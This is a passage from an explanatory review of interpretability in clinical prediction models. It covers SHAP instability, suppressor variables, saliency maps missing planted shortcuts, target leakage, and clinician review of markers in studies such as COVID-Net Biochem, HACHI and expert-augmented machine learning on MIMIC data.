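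Versions of SHAP that fill gaps with random values can instead give all the credit to whichever copy the model uses. That choice may be arbitrary, so the credit can shift to the other copy when developers retrain the model on slightly different patients. Luo and colleagues found signs of this instability in an American health survey. They split the training data into five parts and repeatedly selected the markers with above-median SHAP scores. The selections had a stability of 0.398 on a measure that adjusts for chance overlap. Their method, which scores markers in groups so that related ones tend to be kept or dropped together, reached 0.593. It also kept fewer markers (23 against 43), so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

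When two markers carry the same information, retraining without one of them, known as ablation, doesn't show which one the original model used. If the new model reaches the same accuracy by using the room code instead, a developer might wrongly conclude that the old model had ignored the machine. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A similar problem affects even models that developers regard as transparent. Additive models, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, fit a separate risk curve for each marker and add the curves up. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several ways in which the data don't determine a single set of curves, and they urge caution in calling such models interpretable.

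### Suppressors score highly without any link to the disease

A suppressor can mislead a clinician even when every score is correct. Suppose a device measures a signal of illness, z, but adds random noise, d. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Marker 1 is the measurement, z + d. Marker 2 is a reading from the same device with no sample in it, which gives d alone.

The blank reading contains no information about the illness, but subtracting it from the measurement leaves exactly z. The best model therefore gives the measurement a weight of 1 and the blank reading a weight of −1, and makes no errors. Without the blank reading, the best estimate of z is half the measurement. The error is then z − (z + d)/2 = (z − d)/2, and its average square is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A model with no markers has a mean squared error of 1, so deleting the blank reading loses half of the reduction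 in error that the two markers achieved together.

| | Measurement (z + d) | Blank reading (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the illness signal | 0.71 | 0 |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley share of the reduction in error | 75% | 25% |
| Mean squared error after shuffling the marker | 4 | 2 |
| Mean squared error after deleting it and retraining | 1 | 0.5 |

A clinician who sees the blank reading on the list could correctly say that it has nothing to do with the illness, but removing it would make the model worse. However, if another hospital took its blank readings from a different device, subtracting them would add noise instead of removing it. The error would rise to 2, the same as after shuffling, and the hospital would do better without the model.

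*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces the problem with the same arithmetic and shows that SHAP and LIME also assign importance to suppressors in a more complex model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives a similar result for permutation importance.

A familiar clinical marker, such as age, can be a suppressor. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to classify a reading as high or normal.

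Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, carbohydrates raise the reading but don't affect whether the patient has diabetes. A reading of 130 means an 87% chance of diabetes after 40 grams of carbohydrate but only 1% after 80 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley values therefore make a big breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. In another simulation, a high body mass index appears protective for the same reason, even though it raises the risk. Martin and Haufe's corrected score gives breakfast no importance, but calculating it requires a diagram of what causes what, which developers often lack.

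A simpler correction for linear models scores each marker by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. In the device example, the measurement gets 1 and the blank reading gets 0. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extends this idea to additive models. In such a model, a suppressor can have a steep risk curve, which readers tend to take as evidence that risk rises or falls with the marker. The paper's method, PatternGAM, fits each marker's curve to the outcome separately from the other markers, which flattens the curve if the marker has no association with the outcome. On test images whose informative parts the researchers already knew, PatternGAM identified those parts better than popular attribution methods did.

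The researchers also applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts death from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, a public database. In slides on the work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe one marker that the model used although it had no association with death. Another had a weak association, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted death by itself but had no effect on the model's predictions once the other markers were included. The slides list "unfair model rejection" among the consequences of confusing suppressors with other markers.

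PatternGAM can warn a clinician that a marker may be a suppressor, but developers can't use its scores to decide which markers are safe to delete. The blank reading scores zero even though deleting it would make the model less accurate. The type of scanner scores high because it is associated with the disease in the training data. Some markers are informative only in combination, so scoring each one separately would miss them.

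When a marker in a table of patient data has a high importance score, the model's output depends on that marker or on something closely correlated with it. The score doesn't show that the marker is associated with the disease, let alone that it causes the disease. It also doesn't show whether the model would be better without the marker, because it describes the current model, and developers would have to train a new one to remove the marker.

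### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In a table, the type of scanner has its own named column. An image has only pixels, so developers rely on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction, and someone has to recognise what those parts have in common. Researchers test how well this works by planting a shortcut in the training images and checking whether the maps reveal it.

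Zhou and colleagues planted signals such as watermarks and blurring in photographs of birds and assigned the species labels at random, so a network could be accurate only by using the planted signal. About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. They then tested five methods that map which parts of an image matter to a network. A correct map would have placed nearly all the importance on the region with the signal. SHAP, the best of the five, placed an average of 69% there, compared with the roughly 40% expected from a random map, since the region covered 40% of the image on average. The methods did no better on conspicuous signals than on faint ones, except for SHAP on watermarks, and they often missed cases where the network relied on a watermark's absence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known signal and check that their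 chosen method finds it.

Maps can also highlight a signal that the model ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of children who had not reached puberty. The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. The maps failed to show when a network relied on the blur. When the X-rays had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network had learned to use one.

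The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Among those who did not know there might be a planted signal, the median rating of the faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the network. Even among participants who knew what to look for, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group used TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, such as a tag.

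Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggest why false alarms are so common. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of the dogs and half of the cats in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first set had learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks.

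The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45–67% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area on the saliency maps, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained only 2–3%, in a comparison of the 80/20 and half-and-half sets. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless developers also edit the image and see the prediction change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 networks.

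Some recent methods compare maps from different networks instead of inspecting each map separately. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which tests whether a network relies on an attribute such as the patient's sex. Developers train two more networks, one to recognise the attribute and one to make the diagnosis from balanced data, in which the attribute doesn't help. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then calculates how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after subtracting what both share with the ranking from the network trained on balanced data. The subtraction should also remove much of the importance that regions get merely for being conspicuous, since all three networks are given the same test images.

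In one test, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. All but 50 of the X-rays came from women with fluid or men without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and how they divided the images, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. A patient's sex could be extracted almost as easily from the balanced network as from the biased one, so showing that a network can recognise sex would not have been enough to show that it relied on sex to detect fluid.

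Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified. This raised one network's accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 21% to 75% in a similar test on photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender. On chest X-rays, the same measure rose from 26% to 30% for one network design and fell from 35% to 33% for another. The researchers think that signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, while the fluid appears in different places, so no fixed set of regions separates the two.

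OSCAR also requires developers to name the attribute they suspect and to have images labeled for it. Developers could not have used it to find the chest drains in the public X-ray collections until someone had thought to label them.

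## How are markers removed on a clinician's advice?

Attribution scores can rank markers, but someone still has to decide whether the top-ranked ones belong there. Aboutalebi and colleagues set out a formal procedure for making that decision with a clinician in COVID-Net Biochem, which predicts whether a patient hospitalized with COVID-19 will die or develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

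### The removal loop

1. A clinician goes through the available markers before any training and strikes out those with no sound bearing on the outcome.
2. Developers train a model on the remaining markers.
3. They calculate attribution scores and rank the markers by influence.
4. The clinician reviews the markers at the top of the ranking, such as the first ten.
5. If the clinician rejects any of them, the developers delete those markers and return to step 2. If not, they keep the model.

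The loop must end, because every return to step 2 shortens the list. But it ends when a clinician has no objection to the top markers, whatever the model's accuracy. It can also miss a spurious marker below the cut-off, such as the machine type, whose importance was split with the room code.

Aboutalebi and colleagues wanted clinicians to influence the design of a model. They argue that most developers rely only on measures such as accuracy, which show little about how a model reaches its decisions. Other groups had used attribution scores with clinicians, but only to check a finished model. Aboutalebi and colleagues concede that their method takes longer and needs an expert.

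They also say the clinician should look again after training, because a medically relevant marker can still have too much influence. Their example is heart rate, which they consider acceptable alongside other markers but not as the main basis for predicting death, because an abnormal heart rate can accompany many kinds of severe illness. Deleting heart rate is a crude remedy, since it also removes whatever heart rate contributes in combination with other markers.

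### COVID-Net Biochem

The data came from 1,366 patients at Stony Brook University in New York State. One clinician with more than eight years of experience reviewed the markers. The team trained six main kinds of model. Three of them (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The other three (TabNet, TabTransformer and FTTransformer) are neural networks for tables of data. The team ranked the markers separately for each model, so the final models could use different markers.

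In the first review, the clinician rejected heart rate and the number of days on invasive ventilation. After training, length of stay ranked first for kidney injury in both the LightGBM and the CatBoost model. The clinician thought it was of little use for judging the likelihood of kidney injury, so the team deleted it. The team also removed all three markers from the survival models, because those models tended to rely heavily on them.

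The best survival models, LightGBM and CatBoost, reached an accuracy of 93.55%, averaged over five random splits of the data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients survived. In the test split that Aboutalebi and colleagues report in detail, 237 of the 273 patients did, so a model that predicts survival for everyone would be right 87% of the time. On that split, CatBoost was right for 256 patients but missed 13 of the 36 deaths, while LightGBM missed 9. A random forest, one of two simpler comparison models, scored 87.03% by predicting survival for almost everybody.

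For kidney injury, XGBoost had the highest accuracy, at 88.05%, but predicting no injury for everyone would have been right for 82% of the patients in the reported split. The boosting models still learned something useful, since their AUCs were above 0.89 on both tasks.

These figures don't show whether removing the markers helped. Aboutalebi and colleagues report the ranking but not the accuracy for the models that still included length of stay, so the final models' accuracy can't be compared with theirs. They also didn't test the models at another hospital, where removing a spurious marker should help most.

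They did run an ablation study, but on markers the clinician had endorsed. They retrained the survival models without kidney injury and the kidney injury models without creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

| Model | Survival accuracy, before and after deleting kidney injury | Kidney injury accuracy, before and after deleting creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.30% → 92.23% | 88.05% → 87.17% |
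| LightGBM | 93.55% → 91.13% | 87.91% → 87.32% |
| CatBoost | 93.55% → 92.45% | 87.17% → 86.52% |
| Random forest | 87.03% → 89.45% | 86.15% → 84.98% |
| Logistic regression | 87.32% → 87.69% | 81.97% → 82.05% |

The team concluded that the attribution method had found markers that significantly affect performance, but most of the changes are small. In a test set of 273 patients, each patient accounts for 0.37 percentage points of accuracy, so the fall in XGBoost's survival accuracy amounts to less than one patient. Deleting creatinine had little effect, but the original models may still have relied on it, because the data also included the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function that laboratories usually estimate from creatinine.

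### Irrelevant, or not yet known?

Target leakage is a better reason to reject length of stay than the one the clinician gave, and it is why Cooper and colleagues left length of stay out of their pneumonia models. Kidney injury can prolong a stay, so a model that uses the final length may be predicting the injury from one of its effects. Aboutalebi and colleagues want to identify high-risk patients early enough to take preventive measures, so the useful test for each marker is whether staff would know it by then.

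| Marker | Predicted outcome | Decision | Known at admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Both | Removed | Yes, if it is the first reading |
| Days on invasive ventilation | Both | Removed | No |
| Length of stay | Both | Removed | No |
| Death or discharge | Kidney injury | Removed | No |
| Kidney injury during the stay | Survival | Kept | Only if already present |
| Creatinine | Kidney injury | Kept | Depends on when staff took the sample |

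By this test, the team was right to remove three of the four markers, but not heart rate, which staff can measure within minutes of a patient's arrival. The team also described death or discharge as irrelevant, rather than as available too late.

"Kidney injury during hospitalization" raises the same problem as length of stay, yet the team kept it, and it became the most influential marker for survival. The clinician had good medical reason to accept it, since kidney failure can cause death. But a prediction made on the first day can't use an injury that happens on the tenth. The ablation suggests that dropping this marker would have lowered the boosting models' performance by only 0.07 to 2.4 percentage points.

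Creatinine is harder to judge. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine, so a sample taken before the injury is a legitimate predictor, but a later one may already show the injury. Aboutalebi and colleagues do not report when staff took the samples. The list of markers also includes intensive care admission, ventilator use and particular drugs, all of which staff may have decided on later in the stay.

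### Four physicians and a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In *A generalizable and interpretable model for mortality risk stratification of sepsis patients*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2023) predicted which patients with sepsis would die in intensive care. They used only information from the first 24 hours, which avoided most timing problems.

The team collected 125 variables and ranked them with SHAP. Four physicians then reviewed the top-ranked ones and removed markers that they considered confounding and inconsistent with clinical practice. The team repeated the process and kept the 15 markers that most consistently reached the top, which makes the selection somewhat less vulnerable to the instability of a single ranking.

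| Test patients | Number | Died in intensive care | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training hospital in Boston | 5,525 | 16.4% | 0.84 |
| Other patients at the same hospital, 2008–2019 | 15,532 | 10.7% | 0.87 |
| Hospitals across the United States | 22,617 | 11.0% | 0.83 |
| A hospital in Zigong, China | 1,198 | 35.3% | 0.68 |

The model performed well across the United States but not in Zigong. Zhuang and colleagues suspect the quality of the Chinese data, and note that some patients there who stopped treatment and died soon after leaving count as survivors. Two established scores for very ill patients, SOFA and SIRS, did no better than guessing in Zigong, so the difficulty was probably not unique to this model. We can't tell whether review by four physicians helped, because the team neither names the markers they removed nor reports results for a model that kept them.

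The physicians allowed one surprising pattern. The model assigned a higher risk of death to patients with creatinine below about 2.0 mg/dL, although high creatinine is the usual warning sign. In the training data, patients who died had higher creatinine than survivors (a median of 1.47 against 1.10), so the reversal may appear only when the model also accounts for other kidney markers, such as urea nitrogen. Zhuang and colleagues cite other studies that linked low creatinine to death.

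They also kept heart rate, and the predicted risk rose at rates above roughly 95 beats per minute. The COVID-19 clinician had rejected heart rate for predicting death in a different group of hospital patients.

### Experts who explain the ranking

Researchers can also ask clinicians to explain the top markers, and an explanation is often easy to find. In *Decision Trees for Predicting Mortality in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*, Mamprin, Zelis and colleagues (2021) studied 270 patients at a Dutch hospital who received a new heart valve through a catheter, 30 of whom died within a year. The team ranked the markers with SHAP, discussed the ranking with cardiologists and trained the final model on 13 markers that the experts had confirmed.

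One of the 13 was the month in which the patient recovered from the procedure. The experts suggested that temperature and seasonal illnesses affect recovery. The link to survival could be a coincidence, since 30 deaths average only 2.5 per calendar month. But the team found a similar survival trend over certain months at another centre, which is better evidence than the explanation alone.

The team could have explained some markers whatever the data showed. For example, it linked a low pressure difference across the valve to a weak heart and a high one to severe narrowing. An expert who can explain a link in either direction is unlikely to reject the marker.

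A marker can make clinical sense and still have a problem in its data. One example is the patients' own rating of their general health, since poor health is an obvious reason for a higher risk of death. This score was available for 104 of the 240 survivors but only 7 of the 30 patients who died, and the software treated a missing score as the lowest possible value. The model may therefore have used the marker partly as a sign of who had completed the questionnaire. Mamprin and colleagues acknowledge that missing values contain information and can change a marker's position in the ranking.

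Their model had an AUC of 0.83 and identified about 11 of the 30 deaths. They tested it by repeatedly training on 269 patients and predicting the outcome of the remaining one. However, they had ranked the markers using all 270 patients, so every test patient had already influenced the choice of markers. This tends to make the result look better than it would on new patients, especially in a small dataset. Any team using the removal loop can make this mistake by showing clinicians a ranking based on the test patients.

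### A rule for rare markers

The company KenSci tried a rule that did not require a clinician to judge each marker. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Type 2 Diabetes Prediction and Care Management* (Lim, Singh and colleagues, 2021), its team built models for six outcomes, including the onset of diabetes and damage to the kidneys, nerves and eyes. An automatic procedure selected the markers, and some were baffling. Those for the onset of diabetes included anal cancer and follow-up visits for a foreign body.

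Most of the strange markers were yes/no codes that applied to fewer than 1% of patients. With so few patients, a strong association can easily arise by chance. Lim and colleagues also worried that such markers would be hard to explain to clinicians and would help very few patients. They therefore deleted every yes/no marker that was positive for less than 2% or more than 98% of patients. This removed 67% to 71% of all candidates. They then ran the selection again.

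Cross-validation scores did not fall after developers removed the markers. In cross-validation, developers repeatedly train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. For diabetes onset, the score stayed at 0.77 while the number of markers dropped from 22 to 17. For nerve damage, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74.

The rule is quick and consistent, but a marker's rarity is a poor guide to its relevance. One deleted marker was sickle cell trait, an inherited blood condition that can distort HbA1c, the measure of long-term blood sugar that the same model relied on. The trait could therefore help the model interpret HbA1c, as a suppressor does.

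The rule also can't detect leakage. After the deletions, the markers for nerve damage and eye damage both included a code for "diabetes mellitus with complication". Nerve and eye damage are complications of diabetes, so part of the improvement may come from records in which doctors had already noted or suspected the outcome. Lim and colleagues did not check whether the new markers made clinical sense and left that for later work.

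### HACHI: an AI agent proposes the markers

In the examples so far, the candidate markers came from the columns of a database. Doctors' notes contain far more possible markers than a team could list by hand. A team led from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), which uses an AI agent to search the notes for markers. The agent is a large language model that can run statistical software. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

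The agent first extracts key phrases from the notes and finds those most closely associated with the outcome. It then proposes markers as yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has lost consciousness, and answers each question for every patient. A logistic regression uses the answers to a small, fixed number of these questions. The agent tries replacing the questions one at a time and keeps a replacement if it raises the AUC on patients held back from training. At the end of each round, clinicians and data scientists review the questions, their weights and the patients whose outcomes the model got wrong, and then change the agent's instructions or the data.

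The first test concerned children who arrive at an emergency department after a blow to the head. Doctors want to find those with a brain injury without exposing the others to radiation from a CT scan. The team started with 400 injured children and 400 others from two UCSF campuses and limited the model to five questions. One emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists took part.

| Round | AUC | Problem the team found | Change for the next round |
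|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, or 0.88 after data cleaning | One question revealed scan results and another reflected how staff write notes | Remove patients whose results were already in the notes and reword the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on a test of consciousness raised the predicted risk | Require the direction of each weight to match medical expectations |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Give both campuses equal weight in training |
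| 4 | 0.91 | None that led to another round | – |

In the first round, the team objected to a question about whether the patient had a brain bleed, because doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan that the model was meant to help them decide on. A reviewer who considered only medical relevance would have accepted the question, since a bleed is clearly relevant to brain injury.

If the team had only deleted the question, the scan results would have remained in the notes for the agent to find in another form. The team found that half of the affected patients had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. Other notes mentioned results despite being timestamped before the scan. The team removed these patients, which left 304 cases. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), a reflection on the project by some of its members, suggests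 that the team might have caught the leak sooner if the data extraction had made the timing of the notes visible to everyone.

The other faulty question was whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard test of consciousness. The patient's score is a sign of illness, but the mere mention of the scale is a care-process marker. The remedy here was to reword the questions so that they asked about the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues note that reviewers can change only the agent's general instructions and can't edit individual questions directly.

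The change after the second round is more debatable. It stopped the agent from choosing any question whose weight had the opposite direction to the one expected from the language model's medical knowledge. This can exclude a useful suppressor, and it would have blocked the low-creatinine pattern in the sepsis model. In this case the AUC stayed at 0.90, so the rule did no measurable harm.

The final model's AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay. It identified 91% of the injured children and correctly cleared 81% of the uninjured ones. PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision, identified 94% of the injured children but correctly cleared only 56% of the uninjured ones, although the researchers had to apply it to the notes instead of examining the children. A model built from a single list of known risk factors, with no rounds of review, had an AUC of 0.85, compared with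 0.91 for HACHI.

In the second test, HACHI predicted kidney injury after general surgery, and the clinician helped most by adding markers. The default instructions limited the agent to the patient's characteristics, but an anaesthetist and the rest of the team pointed out that the type of surgery often matters more. After they told the agent to consider it and made other changes, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. More precise questions and a search for relevant medicines raised it to 0.73, though none of the ten final questions is mainly about a medicine. The team accepted a fast heart rate as a marker, so this is another model that uses a marker the COVID-19 clinician had rejected.

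Feng and colleagues provide stronger evidence than the COVID-19 study because they report the results of each round. But the team usually made several changes at once, so we can't separate the effect of removing markers from that of cleaning the data or adding new questions. The reviewers could also see results on the held-out patients between rounds and adjust the model in response, which may have inflated the later scores. The kidney study had a cleaner test on patients from a later period, April to December 2024. On those patients, the AUC was 0.61 in the first round, 0.77 in the second and 0.76 in the third.

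According to UCSF's *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026), each team spent less than eight hours in total on its review, a process that often takes months, and the researchers now plan to test the models in real clinical settings. But every reviewer so far has come from the same institution, and only one clinician took part in each study. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the team's expertise and call for studies of whether different teams would arrive at similar models.

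## How well do clinicians judge which markers are misleading?

Clinicians reviewing a finished model usually see how it uses a marker before they judge the marker, so the model may influence their judgment. The cardiologists, for example, found a reason for whichever link the ranking had shown them. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) avoided this by asking clinicians to estimate the risk of many groups of patients without showing them how many had died. They then compared the estimates with the records, which allowed them to find errors in both.

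### Rating rules without seeing the outcomes

The data came from MIMIC-II, an early release of the MIMIC database, and covered 24,508 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2008. They included 17 markers for each patient that standard severity scores use, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. The outcome was death in hospital.

A method called RuleFit turned the markers into yes/no rules, such as "older than 75, with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". It builds many small decision trees and takes the rules from the paths through them. A logistic regression then uses each rule as a marker, with the value 1 for patients who fit the rule and 0 for everyone else. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 kept a nonzero weight.

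Fifteen clinicians at UCSF rated all 126 rules on a website. For each rule, they saw the typical value and range of the markers among the patients who fitted it, next to the same figures for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death from 1 (much lower than average) to 5 (much higher). The task took 41 minutes on average.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. They then calculated, for each rule:

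rank difference = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' rating

A difference of −49 means that the clinicians ranked the rule 49 places higher in risk than it ranked in the data. It doesn't show how far apart the risks are. If many rules have similar death rates, a small error in the ratings can move a rule many places in the ranking.

On the whole, the clinicians judged well. When the team sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the death rate rose from each group to the next. The team then tried to explain the 12 most disputed rules, six that the clinicians ranked as riskier than the death rates suggested and six that they ranked as less risky.

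### Two faults in the data

One of the 12 rules described patients with a fast heart rate and a score of 8 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). The clinicians ranked this group's risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the data. The discrepancy came from intubated patients, who had a breathing tube in the windpipe. Staff could not assess their responsiveness, so the database listed them with the lowest possible score.

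The team confirmed this with the people who maintain the database and used a later release to separate the two kinds of patient. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The death rate for the two groups together is about 20%, because 84% of the patients were intubated. The clinicians were thinking of patients in a real coma, but the model was trained on data in which those patients were a small minority. Researchers had largely ignored the problem, although Google Scholar listed more than 10,000 citations of MIMIC by the end of 2018.

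The second fault concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's arterial blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, so the clinicians gave a low risk to two groups that had one. The data gave these groups a higher risk, for a reason that takes several steps to see:

1. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients. About 94% of the patients without a ratio had no breathing tube, whereas 60% of those with one were intubated.
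2. The developers filled each gap with the average ratio, 332.6.
3. The two rules applied to ratios above roughly 337 and 342, so they excluded every patient with a filled-in value.
4. That left only patients whose ratio staff had measured, most of whom were intubated.

Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of those who were not. The death rate for the two groups together was about 10%. The clinicians' low estimate was right for patients who were not intubated, but the model was using the ratio largely as a proxy for intubation. Intubation was not one of the 17 markers, but the team could predict it from those markers with 97% accuracy.

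A conventional review would probably have missed this fault. The oxygen ratio was the most important marker in a model that predicted death, and it also influenced the clinicians' ratings the most, so a clinician who saw it at the top of a ranked list would have had good reason to approve it. The fault showed only because the clinicians had to say how high the risk was, rather than whether the marker was relevant.

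### Where the clinicians were wrong

Two other rules described patients with a median age of about 81 who were alert and had good oxygen ratios. The clinicians ranked these rules 44 and 48 places too high. In the data, being over 80 did not necessarily raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's body was otherwise working well. This may be partly because doctors send only the fitter of their oldest patients to intensive care, in which case the pattern would hold only while they keep doing so.

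The clinicians also underestimated the risk in four groups with high blood urea nitrogen or high bilirubin, a possible sign of liver trouble. Earlier studies had already linked both markers to death. Most patients in two of the four groups were alert, which may have reassured the clinicians.

| Disputed rules | Clinicians' estimate compared with the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with a fast heart rate and very low coma scores | Higher | The database gave intubated patients the lowest score |
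| 2 with high oxygen ratios | Lower | The rules selected mostly intubated patients |
| 2 with old but otherwise stable patients | Higher | The clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| 4 with high urea nitrogen or bilirubin | Lower | The clinicians underestimated these markers |
| 3 with low coma scores and slower heart rates | Higher | Unclear, though the faulty coma scores may contribute |

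The problem clearly lay in the data for three of the 12 rules and in the clinicians' judgment for about six. A developer who assumed that every large disagreement indicated a spurious marker would therefore have been wrong about half the time.

### Deleting the most disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also tested what happens if developers follow the clinicians' judgment anyway. They removed rules in stages, starting with the most disputed, and tested the resulting models on three sets of patients. The first was the 30% of the original patients they had held back. The second contained the original patients, but the database team had since rebuilt many of their values from the raw records. The third contained new patients, treated from 2008 to 2012.

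Removing rules lowered the AUC on the first set. On the other two sets, removing the most disputed rules raised it, but keeping only the 53 least disputed rules lowered it again. The researchers' explanation is that the remaining rules are more trustworthy but eventually too few to describe the patients.

The ratings also reduced the amount of training data the model needed. With only the less disputed rules, its performance on the later release levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 when it could use every rule. This advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested the model on the later release. The ratings therefore helped when the data changed between training and use, as we would expect if they filtered out patterns peculiar to the old records.

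All the patients came from one hospital, so the study can't show whether the ratings would help elsewhere. The hospital also changed its record-keeping software in 2008, which makes it hard to separate the effects of new patients and treatments from those of new software. Developers must also decide how many rules to remove. If they use an internal test to decide, they will tend to remove none, so they need a second dataset to choose the number and ideally a third to test the result.

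Instead of deleting disputed rules, developers can shrink their weights. In the simplest version of this method, the penalty on each rule is proportional to:

|rank difference| / standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings

The standard deviation measures how much the clinicians disagree with one another. A rule therefore gets the largest penalty when the clinicians agree among themselves but not with the data. Gennatas and colleagues report similar results with a version of this method. The method requires several raters, so the COVID-19 team, which had only one clinician, could not have used it.

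### When is a child ready to breathe without a ventilator?

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to predicting when children on ventilators are ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. If staff wait too long, the ventilator can injure the child's lungs or the child may develop pneumonia, but if they remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back.

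The researchers used records of 1,436 intubations from two children's intensive care units at the same academic medical centre. They trained the model on 80% of the data from one unit and kept the second unit's data for an external test. Every four hours, the model predicted whether staff would extubate the child 12 hours later without needing to replace the tube within 48 hours.

RuleFit selected 46 rules, each defining a group of patients. Nineteen doctors, four nurses and two respiratory therapists rated each group's chance of success, which took a median of 20 minutes. Their average ratings accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in success rates between the groups.

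The team divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings and removed the rules with the largest scores. Close agreement among clinicians can therefore raise a rule's score a great deal. For one rule, the clinicians' rank was only nine places from the model's, but they agreed so closely that the score was 31. Another rule, with a gap of 18 places, scored 22 because the ratings varied more. If clinicians share a mistaken belief, their agreement will still raise the score, and Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that a common bias would make the ratings unhelpful.

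| Model | AUC, first unit | Change (95% confidence interval) | AUC, second unit | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | – | 0.791 | – |
| 1 rule removed | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.008 to 0.002) | 0.797 | +0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules removed | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) | 0.799 | +0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules removed | 0.813 | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | 0.797 | +0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
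| 7 rules removed | 0.810 | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | 0.797 | +0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules removed | 0.808 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.795 | +0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules removed | 0.808 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.796 | +0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| Weights shrunk instead | 0.812 | −0.005 (−0.013 to 0.003) | 0.796 | +0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

The pattern resembles the one in the Boston data. Removing a few rules barely reduced performance at the first unit and improved it at the second, while removing more reduced the benefit. But the largest gain was only 0.007. Digitale and colleagues call the differences "unlikely to be clinically meaningful" and suggest that the patients in the two units were too similar for the method's value to be visible. They also had no third dataset for choosing the number of rules, so they report every version.

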